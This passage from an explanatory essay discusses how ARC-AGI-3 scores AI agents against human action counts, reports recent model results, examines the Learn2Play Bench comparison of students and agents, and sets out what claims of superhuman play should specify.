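Here $a$ is the number of actions the program took and $h$ is the median number among people who completed the level. A program that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more: in a six-level game the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so a program that finishes only the first level gets at most 4.8%.

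In March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.50%. The models were completing hardly any levels beyond the easiest. A program that finished every level, however slowly, would score at least 4%, because the test stops it after five times the human number of actions and a level finished at that limit is worth 4%.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning between turns and compresses long histories. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on the adapted setup, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But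 Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The adapted setup may be fairer for comparing agents with people, who also remember their earlier reasoning without writing it down. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn these games from less interaction than people need, but not that it learns with less effort, because the action count excludes thinking between actions. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while people received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game,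 so the cost comparison depends on whether one counts people's pay or their brains' energy use.

### Who counts as the human player

ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. The private games used for the models' scores are harder.

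The median number of actions leaves out everyone who got stuck, which makes the human baseline stronger than a typical player. But the study paid people for solving games, not for saving actions, so they may have explored more freely than they would have in an efficiency contest. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline and switched to the median in April 2026, partly because a lucky early choice could affect the result too much.

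In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Players got five or ten attempts at each game and could learn from their earlier attempts. Between 21 and 30 students played each game.

| Player | Peak score | Average over all attempts |
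|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students reached higher peak scores than any agent, but the comparison favours the students. They take the best student separately for each game, but average each agent's peak over three trials. If 25 students were equally skilled and their peaks varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best peak would still be about 20 points above the average. The best agents beat the top five students on both peak and average score, and even the best student in each game had a lower average than those agents.

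The study is more convincing about how people and agents differ. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the top students' action sequences had an average similarity of 0.54 from one attempt to the next, compared with 0.66 for the agents. After a worse attempt, the students reached a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, and the agents 22%. People seem to try more new strategies than agents, which more often repeat one that works.

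An agent that starts with random moves, like the Atari agents, would do very badly on a first attempt at ARC-AGI-3. The designers rejected any level after the first that random play could beat within a million steps. On these later levels, an agent rewarded only for completing a level would probably still have nothing to learn from after a million actions, whereas a median player finishes some of them in about 50. Agents trained only on score can become very strong with enough practice, but these tests allow almost none.

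### What a claim of superhuman play should specify

"Superhuman" can refer to strength, adaptability or both, and neither makes an agent play like a person.

A claim about an agent's strength should give the human baseline, the conditions in the table above, the number of games and the margin. For example, one could write that DQN, after about 926 hours of practice and with no added reaction delay, averaged 401 points in Breakout, nearly 13 times the 2015 tester's average and just under half the world record.

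Claims about adaptability should be based on tests that include a change the agent didn't train for. HackAtari alters the game, the attacks on KataGo changed the opponent, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the game altogether. Researchers should report how much new practice the agent and the human players each had, whether the agent's weights could change during that practice, and whether people found the altered game any harder.

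How closely an agent plays like a person should be measured separately from its score, using measures such as how often its moves match those of players at a given level, what mistakes it makes and how it explores. An agent can become less humanlike as its score rises. GPT-6 Astra finished most levels in fewer actions than the median person, which is evidence that it learns well but also that it is a poorer model of how people learn.
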